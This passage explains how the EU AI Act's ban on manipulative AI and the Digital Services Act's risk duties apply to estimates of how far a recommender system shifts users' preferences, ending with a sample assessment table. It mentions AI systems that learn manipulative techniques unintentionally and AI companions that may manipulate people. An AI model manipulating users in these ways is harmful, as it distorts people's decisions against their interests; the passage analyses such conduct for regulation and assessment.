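Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

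An estimate of how far an AI system shifted people's preferences is mainly evidence about what they would otherwise have decided. Even a shift of 20 points towards sensational news would not show that anyone's ability to decide was impaired, or that anyone suffered significant harm.

Under the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, a distorting effect is enough for the ban to apply, even if nobody intended it. The ban also covers systems that learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, and here the guidelines cite the 2023 paper on characterising manipulation. It does not cover incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

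The guidelines require a "plausible" or "reasonably likely" causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The effects need not have happened yet, but scientific knowledge and available information about the system's real-life effects must sufficiently indicate that they are likely. Authorities should normally consider the average person in the affected group. This test comes from consumer law, where it is explicitly not statistical, so an authority need not prove that a certain percentage of people were affected. A threshold of 5 points therefore has no direct legal counterpart.

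The guidelines cover confounding in ordinary language. Harm does not count if it results from external factors that the provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as events in a user's personal life. But their discussion of causation gives no confidence level and no rule for a range of estimates that includes zero. Because the standard is plausibility, such a range might still be enough to establish the causal link.

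Some of the guidelines' principles conflict. The guidelines tell authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This resembles a presumption of innocence. But they also tell authorities to aim for a high level of protection and consider indirect effects when judging whether harm is significant, which is closer to precaution. They add that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, but don't specify whether it should count for or against the provider.

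Courts may settle some of these questions. The European Commission notes in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. There has been little time for cases. According to the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, the enforcement rules for the bans apply only from 2 August 2026, and member states reported lacking practical experience. The report also says that the bans already cover the most harmful uses of addictive design and may cover AI companions that manipulate people.

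Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks from their algorithms. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The risks include actual or foreseeable negative effects on elections, public debate and mental well-being, so a platform cannot ignore a possible effect just because nobody has proved it.

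Article 34 requires platforms to consider both the severity and the probability of each risk. A range of estimates helps with severity, since its upper end shows how large the shift in preferences could be. It does not provide a probability, which requires a prior or evidence from experiments, and the article does not specify how to obtain one. Neither law sets a threshold for preference shifts or specifies what to do when a range includes values above and below it.

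### What an assessment should report

Since the law leaves these choices open, an assessor should state them in the report. The *estimand* is the exact quantity that the study tries to estimate, including whose preferences it covers and over what period. In the example of the 10,000 users, the report could contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The same users over the same months, without the recommender that promoted the topic |
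| Estimand | The percentage of all users who would move towards the topic if everyone saw the recommender, minus the percentage if nobody did |
| Assumptions | Γ is at most 1.5 on Tan's scale; exposure affects only the exposed user; the measure of preferences is accurate |
| Range | 2.1 to 29.2 points, or about 0.2 to 31 with sampling error |
| Breakdown value | Γ = 1.6 for "the effect is positive" and 1.37 for "the effect exceeds 5 points", before sampling error |
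| Calibration | Failing to record who follows politicians' accounts would have created confounding of Γ = 1.5 |

On these figures, the assessor would find that the recommender moved people towards the topic, but could not determine whether the shift exceeded 5 points. The calibration makes it hard to defend a claim that it did, because a hidden factor as strong as one ordinary recorded trait could overturn that claim. A finding of manipulation would also need evidence about the recommender's training objective and what users knew.
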